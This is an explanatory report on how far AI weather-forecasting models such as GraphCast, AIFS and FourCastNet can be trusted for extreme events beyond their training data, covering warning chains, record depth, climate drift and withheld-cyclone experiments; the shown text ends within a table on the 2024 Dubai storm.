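# Reliability of AI-based early warning systems for extreme weather outside their training data

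## How AI-based weather warnings are made

An early warning system for extreme weather uses measurements of the atmosphere to forecast floods, heatwaves and storms, and gives people advice they can act on before these arrive. For about seventy years, forecasters have relied on physics-based models, which are computer programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion numerically. Since 2025, several public weather services have also run AI weather models every day. These are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They now match or beat the best physics-based models at a fraction of the cost, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026). That comparison is for weather in general, however. The networks are trained on a few decades of weather, which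 often include no examples of the most damaging events.

### From measurement to response

In 2024 the aid organisation GiveDirectly sent money to people along the Niger River in Nigeria's Kogi State before a flood arrived. According to Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026), 3,250 people received early payments between 29 August and 6 October, and the water peaked on 21 October. Recipients got $105 at first. Families used the money to move the young and the elderly to safety and to build bamboo platforms and rafts that kept their food dry. GiveDirectly's staff timed the payments using flood forecasts, including those from Flood Hub, Google's AI-based flood service, and with help from residents who watched the water level.

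A weather warning depends on seven components in sequence: observations, a starting state, a weather forecast, a hazard model, an alert threshold, a message and a response. Any of them can fail, and only some use machine learning.

Satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft and river gauges supply the observations. Where stations are few, forecasts start from poorer information about current conditions, and it is hard to check afterwards whether they were right.

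A forecast needs a complete starting state, but observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. Weather centres fill the gaps through data assimilation, adjusting a short forecast from a few hours earlier towards the new observations to produce a starting state called an analysis. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, point out that data assimilation also screens out bad readings, corrects for instrument bias and keeps the starting state physically balanced. Most AI weather models still depend on physics-based systems for this step.

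That dependence can make a forecast worse even in ordinary weather. In May 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, substantially changed its analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests before the change, the new analysis raised the near-surface temperature errors of ECMWF's existing AI model by up to 20%. The errors grew because the statistics of the model's inputs differed somewhat from those of its training data. Further training, which included about five months of the new analyses, removed the added error except for a small remainder in the Arctic, which the researchers suspect is due to a shortage of winter data.

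Machine learning has changed the weather forecast more than any other step in producing a warning. A hazard model then converts the forecast weather into a hazard, such as rain into river flow, or temperature and humidity into heat stress. Some hazard models also use neural networks, including the one behind Google's river forecasts. Errors in the weather forecast carry over into the hazard model's output, and the hazard model adds its own. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, the inputs to its model for flash floods in cities are averages over squares of 20 by 20 kilometres. A cloudburst can be much smaller than that.

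Someone then has to decide how severe a forecast must be to trigger an alert. The threshold may be a river level, or a 30% chance of exceeding that level. If a model tends to underestimate extremes, its forecast can stay just below the threshold even when a flood occurs.

Warning messages are hard to keep consistent because model forecasts can swing widely from one run to the next. Hurricane forecasters prefer to adjust gradually. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that the US National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because decisions such as large evacuations depend on each forecast. This is sensible on most days, but it could be harmful when a sudden jump to an unprecedented value is correct.

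People may be unable to act on even a good message. According to World Meteorological Organization figures cited by the Rockefeller Foundation, 81% of national weather services report providing climate services for health, while 23% of health ministries run a surveillance system that uses weather information. In a planning exercise in Nigeria, nearly every preparedness action that participants named needed weeks of notice, but the forecasts they wanted gave them only days.

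### How a physics-based model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each cell. It uses the laws of motion, heat and conservation of mass to compute how those values change over the next few minutes. It updates every cell and repeats the calculation until it has covered the coming ten or fifteen days. The model represents clouds and turbulence smaller than a cell with approximate formulas.

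The laws of motion apply even to a storm stronger than any before it, which is the main reason to trust a physics-based weather model with an unprecedented event. The model's approximate formulas are less certain to hold, because scientists tuned them to past weather.

ECMWF's physics-based system is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has a grid spacing of roughly 0.1 degrees, about 10 kilometres, and researchers usually measure AI models against it. They also use its starting state, the HRES analysis (HRES-fc0 in the papers), as a record of what the weather was. Small errors in a starting state grow within days, so ECMWF also runs the IFS ensemble, about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If a river floods in 10 of the 50 forecasts, the estimated chance of a flood is 20%. ECMWF had already made HRES identical to the ensemble's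 undisturbed "control" forecast when it renamed the HRES data stream "ENS control" with the 2026 upgrade.

### How an AI weather model learns

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. A weather centre produces such a reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running one fixed data assimilation system over several decades of old observations. ERA5 gives a model's estimate of the atmosphere for every hour and every cell of a grid with a spacing of about 30 kilometres, even over oceans where nobody measured anything. Gusts and cloudbursts narrower than a grid cell appear weaker in ERA5 than they were.

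Write *x*(*t*) for the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, which in practice means many millions of numbers. The network is a function *f* with adjustable weights, and its forecast for six hours later is

*x̂*(*t* + 6h) = *f*(*x*(*t*)).

The training program compares this forecast with the ERA5 state for the same hour, computes an error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for many different dates. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own output as its next input: *x̂*(*t* + 12h) = *f*(*x̂*(*t* + 6h)). Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Errors build up as the network reuses its output, and developers often train it over several consecutive steps to limit this.

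ECMWF trained the AI ensemble it introduced in May 2026 for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. It then trained the network for another 7,900 steps on its own operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. This second stage, called fine-tuning, fitted the network to the kind of starting state it receives in daily use. An event with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring each year, so the chance that the 44 years of ERA5 data contain even one at a given place is only about 36%.

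The network contains no equations of motion. It learns its physics from data, apart from a few bounds that developers impose, such as the rule that rainfall cannot be negative. The usual verification scores can miss faults in that physics. In the first version of ECMWF's single-forecast AI model, vertical air movement in the large-scale tropical circulation was too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues corrected this in the second version, but the correction did not directly improve the scores.

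AI models let weather services produce forecasts faster. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told CBS News that its AI model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based counterpart needs.

Google has begun to rely less on physics-based data, which reach an AI model with a six-hour lag. Its newest model, presented in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), takes in live satellite images every hour and trains partly on weather station readings. But Google still lists physics-based data among the model's sources, with the HRES analysis as an input and ERA5 in the training data.

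### Single forecasts and ensembles

GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University in Shanghai are deterministic models, which means each gives one value for each place and time. They differ in how they limit the build-up of error. GraphCast takes six-hour steps throughout. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and uses the longest that fits, so a five-day forecast takes five steps instead of twenty. FuXi passes the forecast to a second network after day 5 and to a third after day 10.

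A deterministic model trained on squared error tends to predict the average of the plausible outcomes, which weakens the extremes in its forecasts. In July 2026, NOAA stopped using squared error to train its own deterministic model. This and other changes reduced blurring in longer forecasts and improved forecasts of cyclone intensity, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026).

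An AI ensemble is a set of forecasts from a model trained to represent the range of possible outcomes. GenCast, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise produces a different forecast, and 50 forecasts make up the ensemble. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) ensemble feed the noise into the network itself.

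The training score keeps these forecasts from all collapsing onto the same average. In the method that ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* sets out, the network makes two forecasts, *a* and *b*, with different noise, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rates the pair against the true value *y*. For two forecasts the score can take the form

½(|*a* − *y*| + |*b* − *y*|) − ½|*a* − *b*|,

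where lower is better. The first part penalises distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for distance between the forecasts. On average the network does best when its forecasts scatter as widely as the real outcomes do. The 2026 version of the AIFS ensemble uses a multi-scale score instead.

In the research project behind its AI ensemble, NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast on its own analyses and saved copies of the model's weights at several points during the process. Together, these copies supplied 31 forecasts. This method does not train the ensemble to have the right spread among its forecasts. In its announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA identified the range of outcomes as the area for future improvement.

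### Hits, misses and false alarms

Checking a warning system begins with counting. Suppose that a town had flood warnings, or none, on 1,000 days, with these invented results:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 15 hits | 10 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 5 misses | 970 correct all-clears |

A hit is an event with a warning, a miss is an event without one, and a false alarm is a warning without an event. Suppose that over 1,000 days there are 20 events and a system issues 25 warnings, 15 of which come true. Precision is the share of warnings that came true, 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall, which weather services often call the "probability of detection", is the share of events that had a warning, 15 of 20, or 75%. The system was right on 98.5% of all days, but a system that never issued a warning would have been right on 98%.

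Probabilistic forecasts also need to be calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For example, a flood should occur on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of flooding.

None of these figures separately measures performance on unprecedented events. If two of the town's twenty floods were larger than any in the training data, and both were among the five misses, recall would still be 75%.

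### Who runs AI forecasts and who issues the warnings

ECMWF put its single-forecast AI model into operation in February 2025 and the AIFS ensemble, which runs 51 forecasts alongside the physics-based system, on 1 July 2025. Both now cover temperature, wind, rain, snow cover and ocean waves, and the ensemble's products include tropical cyclone tracks. ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the May 2026 upgrade, so recent comparisons with those two models come from researchers who run them themselves. National weather services receive ECMWF's forecasts and decide on public warnings.

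In the United States, NOAA has run three global AI systems since 17 December 2025: a deterministic model (AIGFS), a 31-member ensemble (AIGEFS) and a hybrid that combines this ensemble with the physics-based one. The hybrid consistently outperformed both ensembles in initial testing, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA describes the output as guidance for forecasters. It continues to invest in numerical modelling for small, violent events. On 3 November, NOAA (2026) put into service a new regional model with a 3-kilometre grid and hourly updates, intended for thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods.

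The National Hurricane Center, part of NOAA, also uses a cyclone model from Google DeepMind, but people at the centre still decide what to tell the public. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that AI output is one form of guidance among others and that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. However, Lowry's figures show that up to early September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the centre's own. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's October landfall from the start, but that the centre's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

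China's National Satellite Meteorological Center, part of the China Meteorological Administration, presented two AI models on 29 October 2026. China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026) describes one that analyses satellite images of typhoons every 15 minutes. It writes a report for forecasters within 27 seconds and attaches the images so that they can check the report. The centre had already used this model on Typhoon Surigae in September. The other model uses two hours of satellite data to predict severe thunderstorms up to four hours ahead.

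Google is the only operator discussed here that sends AI forecasts to the public without a government forecaster in between. WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts to Google Search and Maps. Flood Hub provides river forecasts and alerts up to seven days ahead to governments, aid groups and people at risk, and Google says its river forecasts cover more than 2 billion people. Google has since added forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, which it announced in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. It does not present any of these forecasts as official warnings. A notice on Google Research's *Flood Hub* describes the flood conditions as approximate and "for informational purposes only", and directs users to official sources. GiveDirectly nevertheless used Flood Hub to help decide when to pay people in Kogi, and others will probably do the same where official forecasts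 are limited.

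## Deciding whether an event lies outside the training data

No two days have exactly the same weather worldwide, so every state that an AI weather model has to forecast is absent from its training data. An event should therefore count as outside those data only if it differs from them in a way that affects the hazard. It can do so in at least six ways, and each needs a different check.

| What is new | Example | What to compare |
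|---|---|---|
| Strength in one place | The hottest June day in a town's history | The local record |
| Strength anywhere | A hurricane deeper than any in ERA5 | The most extreme value worldwide |
| Combination | A storm surge that meets a high tide | How often the values occur together |
| Place | A flood on a river without gauges | Where the training measurements come from |
| Climate | A familiar weather pattern in a warmer atmosphere | Average conditions now and in the training period |
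| Inputs | Starting states from an upgraded analysis | The statistics of the inputs now and in training |

Unfamiliar inputs can make a forecast worse even when the weather is ordinary, as ECMWF found when it ran its existing AI model on its new analysis. Weather centres can check for unfamiliar inputs automatically. The other differences take more judgement, because an event can be outside the training data by one comparison but not by another.

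### Unprecedented in one place but not worldwide

In June 2021, Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's record before that week. Hot deserts also get that warm. Because an AI weather model learns from the whole globe and uses largely the same weights everywhere, it may learn to forecast an event unprecedented in one region from similar events in other regions, which researchers call translocation. This could also apply to the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, since wetter regions often get as much rain. If an event is stronger than anything in the worldwide data, the model has to extrapolate.

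However, a matching temperature from another place is weak evidence that an event lies within the training data, because the same temperature can come from different weather. Heat in the Sahara builds up over bare, dry ground, while Lytton lies among forested mountains at 50 degrees north. Saharan examples help only if the network has learned something about heat that holds in both places.

### Record depth

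A margin of 3 °C over the old record means more in a steady climate than in a variable one. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, therefore measure the margin in units of local variability. For each grid cell and calendar month, the local record *r* is the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. The researchers also take the highest value for that month in each of the 43 years and compute the standard deviation *s* of those maxima. The record depth of a new value *x* is

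*d* = (*x* − *r*) / *s*.

Suppose the July record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C. A new value of 43 °C has a depth of (43 − 40) / 1.5 = 2. In a tropical climate with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the same 3 °C margin would have a depth of 6. For cold, *r* is the lowest value, *s* comes from the yearly minima, and the sign of the difference is reversed so that a positive depth always means a broken record.

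Depth is the distance from the previous record, not from the average. If the average July maximum in the example is 37 °C, the old record was two standard deviations above the average and the new value is four above it, so the depth is two standard deviations.

Some record-breaking temperatures are new only for the time of year. For example, a 30 °C day can break the April record in a town where every July reaches 35 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues also use coarse data, with a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees (about 170 kilometres) and values only at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC. These times are 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. standard time in the central United States, so the records there miss the afternoon peak. ERA5 and the HRES analysis also have somewhat different climates, so an event can break a record in one but not the other.

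The models' training periods differ too. GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was trained on ERA5 data up to 2018, while the version of WeatherNext 2 in the same comparison had data up to 2021. The Lytton heatwave is therefore outside GenCast-mini's training data but inside WeatherNext 2's. If the 40 °C record in the example dates from 2021 and the highest value up to 2018 was 38.5 °C, then with the same standard deviation the new value has a depth of 3 relative to GenCast-mini's data. Anyone judging a system should compute depth from that system's training years.

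### New combinations of ordinary values

Storm Éowyn struck Ireland in January 2025 but missed the high tide. Had the two coincided, Galway would have faced nearly six metres of water and Limerick something similar, according to modelling covered in The Irish Times' *Irish cities would have flooded badly had Storm Éowyn coincided with high tide* (2026). Record depth covers one variable at a time, so it can miss a combination like this. Assessing the combination requires the joint distribution, which describes how often values occur together.

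If a surge of a certain height comes once in 10 years on average, and one in 20 such surges coincides with a very high tide, the combination has a return period of 200 years. A 43-year record will probably contain several of these surges and many of these tides, but it has only about a 19% chance of containing both at once.

That calculation assumes that surge and tide are independent, which is reasonable because the moon and sun drive the tide. Heat and drought are different, since dry ground warms faster, and they coincide more often than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. One way to allow for this is the Mahalanobis distance. For two variables that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of *ρ*, the distance *D* is given by

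*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

If heat and soil dryness had a correlation of 0.8, a day two standard deviations hotter than average on soil two standard deviations drier than average would have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. With the same heat on soil two standard deviations wetter than average, the distance would be 6.3, although each value alone would be no more unusual than on the first day. The second day could be much more dangerous to people, because wet soil makes the air humid.

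The formula works best when the data follow a bell curve, which extremes often do not. Users must also choose which variables to include, and with enough variables every day looks new. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) lists statistical methods for records in several variables among the priorities for research, so there is probably no agreed equivalent of record depth for combinations of variables yet.

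### What a short record leaves out

If an event has a return period of *T* years, the chance that *n* years of data contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*.

A 100-year event has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten years of data and about a 35% chance in 43 years. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 years of data.

A global model can partly make up for a short local record by learning from other regions. If 100 regions had independent extremes, 43 years of data would contain about 43 events that were each a 100-year event for their region, even though any single region would probably have had none. An event can therefore easily be absent from the local data while the global data contain dozens of comparable ones.

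A model built for one city lacks that breadth. Dublin City Council is piloting an AI system that could warn of floods 13 to 21 hours ahead, according to Costa (2026) in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*. The council developed the system with EMR, an infrastructure company. South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide* reports that the system uses ten years of historical data and analyses river levels, rainfall patterns and forecasts from Met Éireann, the Irish weather service.

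Ten years of data have about a 10% chance of including a 100-year flood and about a 35% chance of not including even a 10-year flood. If the decade does include a very large flood, one example still gives the system little to learn from. Current river levels should help, because they will show a river rising whether or not the cause is familiar. But the data may not show what happens once the water is higher than it ever was in those ten years, for instance when it first spills over a wall. The Irish project may also expand to other parts of the country. In a county such as Wexford, which has also had repeated floods, the rivers themselves would be new to the system.

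### Records in a warming climate

In a climate that does not change, records become rarer as measurements accumulate. Each of *n* years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/*n*. After 43 years of data, the next year has a 1 in 44 chance of breaking the heat record for a given month. Across all twelve months, each place should still break a monthly heat record about once every four years. Records broken by small margins are therefore routine in forecasting, even without climate change.

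Because of warming, hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, according to a 2025 review by Fischer and colleagues, cited by Van Velthoven and colleagues. The review also concludes that new cold records will become almost non-existent under all emission scenarios. AI models will therefore have to forecast heat outside their training data more often, and such cold less often.

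The margins by which extremes break records are growing too. In *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021), Fischer and colleagues used climate models to study week-long heat extremes that break the previous record by at least three standard deviations. Under high emissions, the probability of such an extreme in 2021–2050 is two to seven times what it was in the three decades before 2021, and for 2051–2080 the factor is between three and 21. In the later period, one would occur somewhere in the northern midlatitudes about every 6 to 37 years. The probability depends on how fast the world is warming, not on how warm it already is. This makes sense because under rapid warming the old records date from a noticeably cooler climate.

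Observations support this. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Unprecedented rise of heat and rainfall extremes in observational data* describes a roughly 1,000-fold increase in "4-sigma" events, which are four standard deviations above the average of a reference period. If values follow a bell curve, only about one in 32,000 should be that high, but these events affected about 3% of the world's land in any given month of 2011–2020. A return period calculated from old data and the 1% yearly chance in the formula above can therefore be badly out of date.

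### Forecasts in colder and warmer climates

Warming also changes the background conditions for ordinary weather. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested how this affects three AI models: an early version of ECMWF's AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The 1955 data came from ERA5 and were about 1.4 °C colder than 2023. The 2049 data came from a physics-based climate simulation and were about 1.5 °C warmer.

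All three models produced skilful forecasts in all three climates. Their typical temperature errors were similar in 2049 and 2023, but larger in 1955. The researchers infer that the dynamics behind day-to-day weather do not change fundamentally as the climate warms. But some forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data. The table gives the approximate change in global average temperature error over ten days, with some values calculated from daily rates.

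| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS 0.2.1 | +0.3 K | about 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

GraphCast had no net temperature drift in 2049 only because its cooling over land cancelled its warming over the tropical oceans. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, so only about 0.4 K of its drift in 2049 seems to come from the warmer conditions. Over land, the drift in all three models was generally strongest where 2049 differed most from 2023. All three also cooled the Weddell Sea off Antarctica sharply, because sea ice had disappeared there in the simulation and the models had no information about ice.

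The result for 2049 may overstate the accuracy of AIFS and GraphCast, because the simulation used a version of ECMWF's physics-based model and both were fine-tuned on data from that system. The test also measured average errors over a whole year, which give little indication of accuracy on the most extreme days.

The starting state probably helps a lot to keep these forecasts accurate, because it is already warm and the model has only ten days to drift. Errors can be far larger without it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models that simulate decades of climate from given sea surface temperatures. The models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and most then came out too cold for 2015–2024. In tests with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere, three of the models implausibly cooled the land. Others, including NeuralGCM, which combines a neural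 network with equations of motion, stayed fairly close to a physics-based model. These tests have no true answer to check against, and some of the models received a warmer ocean with unchanged inputs over land, which is itself a strange combination. Still, the eight models agreed much less in these tests than on the historical climate, so good results inside the training range were a poor guide to behaviour far outside it.

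Researchers can force a model to stay in a warmer climate. *WIND* (2026) imposed 2 K of warming and 14% more humidity on a simulation of Storm Bernd, which flooded parts of Germany in July 2021. Only the global averages were constrained, so the model still generated the local weather, and the warming persisted. This method is useful for studying what a past storm might do in a warmer world, but it does not show that the model would have forecast such a storm correctly.

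A test on data from after the training period is not necessarily hard. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested networks that imitate climate models by predicting monthly temperature and rainfall from emissions. For 2015–2023, just after the training period, errors were mostly lower than in the standard test, which runs to 2100 and so includes much larger changes. When the researchers withheld the lowest-emission scenario from training, the temperature errors of one network, ClimaX, rose by 30% to 135%, depending on which climate model it imitated. Withholding a scenario from the middle of the range did much less harm. The errors of another network, ConvLSTM, hardly changed in any of the tests, so the design of the network also matters.

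Warming so far has been enough to have a measurable effect on AI weather forecasts. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, trained Microsoft's Aurora model only on ERA5 data from 1959 to 1968 and ran it on the following 54 years without further training. The mean squared error of its temperature forecasts rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K², so the typical error grew by about 11%. Errors tended to be larger in years whose temperatures differed more from the training decade, with a correlation of 0.84. Some of this effect may instead come from large changes in the observations behind ERA5 after the 1960s. The correlation was much weaker for some other variables.

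Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, an Nvidia model whose training data end in 2015, underestimated land temperatures from December to February between 2020 and 2025. Nine days ahead, the cold bias averaged 0.45 K for FourCastNet and 0.07 K for Pangu-Weather. The forecasts most resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Using the starting day's temperatures as the nine-day forecast produced no such lag.

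The errors were larger than average for the hottest 10% of temperatures, where FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold and Pangu-Weather 0.34 K too cold. Neither had much bias for the coldest 10%. Landsberg and Barnes attribute this to the training data, which contain two to three times as many examples of the cold extremes of 2020–2025 as of the hot ones. That explanation fits FourCastNet better than Pangu-Weather, which was also too cold when Rackow tested it on 1955, a year with a colder climate than the years in its training data. Both models also started from NOAA's analyses instead of ERA5, and this mismatch could account for part of the bias.

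An error of 0.91 K is small on most days, but it can matter near an alert threshold. If the forecast for the 43 °C day in the earlier example were too low by that much, it would be about 42.1 °C, and the record depth would fall from 2 to 1.4. An alert set to trigger at 42.5 °C would not go out. Newer models should lag less because their training data run closer to the present, but the midpoint of the ERA5 data used to train ECMWF's AI ensemble is still around the start of 2001.

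## What AI weather models do with storms stronger than those they learned from

Unlike gradual warming, a single storm can exceed everything in the training data by a wide margin. Such storms are too rare for a good test, so researchers can instead remove strong storms from the training data, train a new model on the rest and test it on real storms of the kind they removed. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. "Gray swans" are physically possible events missing from the historical record. The model could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to the strongest ones, but it had some success when its training data included strong cyclones from another ocean.

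### Training without strong cyclones

The researchers chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available for training and took much less computing power to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They measured a cyclone's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). The global average is about 1013 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger cyclone. Cyclones are weaker in ERA5 than in reality, so the researchers set their thresholds to suit ERA5. They counted a cyclone as strong (roughly Category 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale) if its pressure fell below 988 hPa, and as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

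They then made five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, chosen at random from times without a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
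| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The random removal is a control. If a model did badly only because it had less data, the models with random removal would do badly too.

The team trained FourCastNet five times on each version of the data, for 25 models in total, using different random initial weights to check that the results did not depend on chance. The test set contained the 20 Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. Each model forecast each cyclone from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts per version of the data. According to the paper's Supporting Information, 13 of the cyclones were in the western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. One of the 20 never happened and appears in ERA5 only because of an error in the physics-based model used to produce the dataset.

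In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The models trained on the full data, or on data with random parts removed, forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken from the start and then recover very slowly. In all 255 of their forecasts, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. If forecasters had treated these as an ensemble and used the share that reached Category 5 as the probability of a Category 5 storm, they would have put it at zero. Agreement between forecasts therefore doesn't show that they are right when the models share the same gap in their training data.

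The other cyclones followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a cyclone passed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones strengthened it for about a day, then much more slowly, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the cyclone had passed 988 hPa, these models weakened it, back towards the range in their training data. This is particularly dangerous for a warning system, because the forecast weakens an unprecedented storm that is already present in the starting state. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

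The usual scores would not have revealed this failure. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the tracks of Category 5 cyclones about equally well, because the winds that steer a cyclone are not rare. The models trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full data, so having less data did not cause the failure.

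Networks have failed in the same way on a far simpler problem. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that together behave chaotically. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly in that part.

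### Learning from other oceans and other kinds of storm

Even without strong tropical cyclones, the training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa. These came from extratropical cyclones, the large low-pressure storms of the middle latitudes, and did not help the models forecast tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Extratropical cyclones get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds can be light even where the pressure is very low. An AI weather model receives the whole state of the atmosphere, so a familiar pressure in an unfamiliar kind of storm is still a new situation. The same caution applies to treating Saharan heat as a precedent for the heat in Lytton.

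Strong cyclones from another ocean were much more useful. Models trained without strong Pacific cyclones forecast strengthening for every Category 5 cyclone in the western Pacific, and models trained without strong Atlantic cyclones did so for every one in the North Atlantic. Many of the forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. In the Pacific, the models did about as well as those trained on the full data in three of the 13 cases and worse in the rest, possibly because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

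This is translocation, and it was not guaranteed. The inputs contain clues to location, such as the shape of the land, so a network could have learned that the pressure in western Pacific cyclones never falls below 988 hPa. Hassanzadeh, quoted in a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), called the result "an encouraging finding that was not expected". The evidence is stronger for the Pacific than for the Atlantic, which had only four test cyclones.

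### Winds that do not match the pressure

Many researchers have suggested adding physical laws to AI weather models to help them with extremes. Sun and colleagues tested whether a broken law could explain FourCastNet's failure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy gradient-wind balance:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

*Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the speed of the wind circling it, *g* is the acleration due to gravity, and *f* depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference. The right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis effects, which act outwards.

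For example, at 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 m/s requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a model halved that slope, the matching wind would be only about 35 m/s, so a forecast wind of 50 m/s would be physically inconsistent with the slope.

The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied the balance at all distances. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, where the strongest winds were closer in than the pressure pattern implied. Models trained on the full data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, but they forecast Category 5 cyclones much better. The failure therefore came mainly from the missing training examples rather than the broken balance. Enforcing the balance might make the winds more realistic without making the model better at forecasting unprecedented storms.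 Checking for the balance would also be a poor way to detect failed forecasts, because the better forecasts break it too.

Bris, a newer AI model with a finer grid over one region, has a similar fault. In a 2026 test on the European windstorm Poly, cited by Messori and colleagues, it missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre and violated key physical balances.

### The Dubai storm

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, disrupted its airport and contributed to about $3 billion in insured losses. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared AI forecasts of the storm with the ERA5 reanalysis. Rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum for the same area in the training data.

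| Source | Highest 12-hour rainfall around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 mm |
| ERA5, training period | 33 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 mm |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
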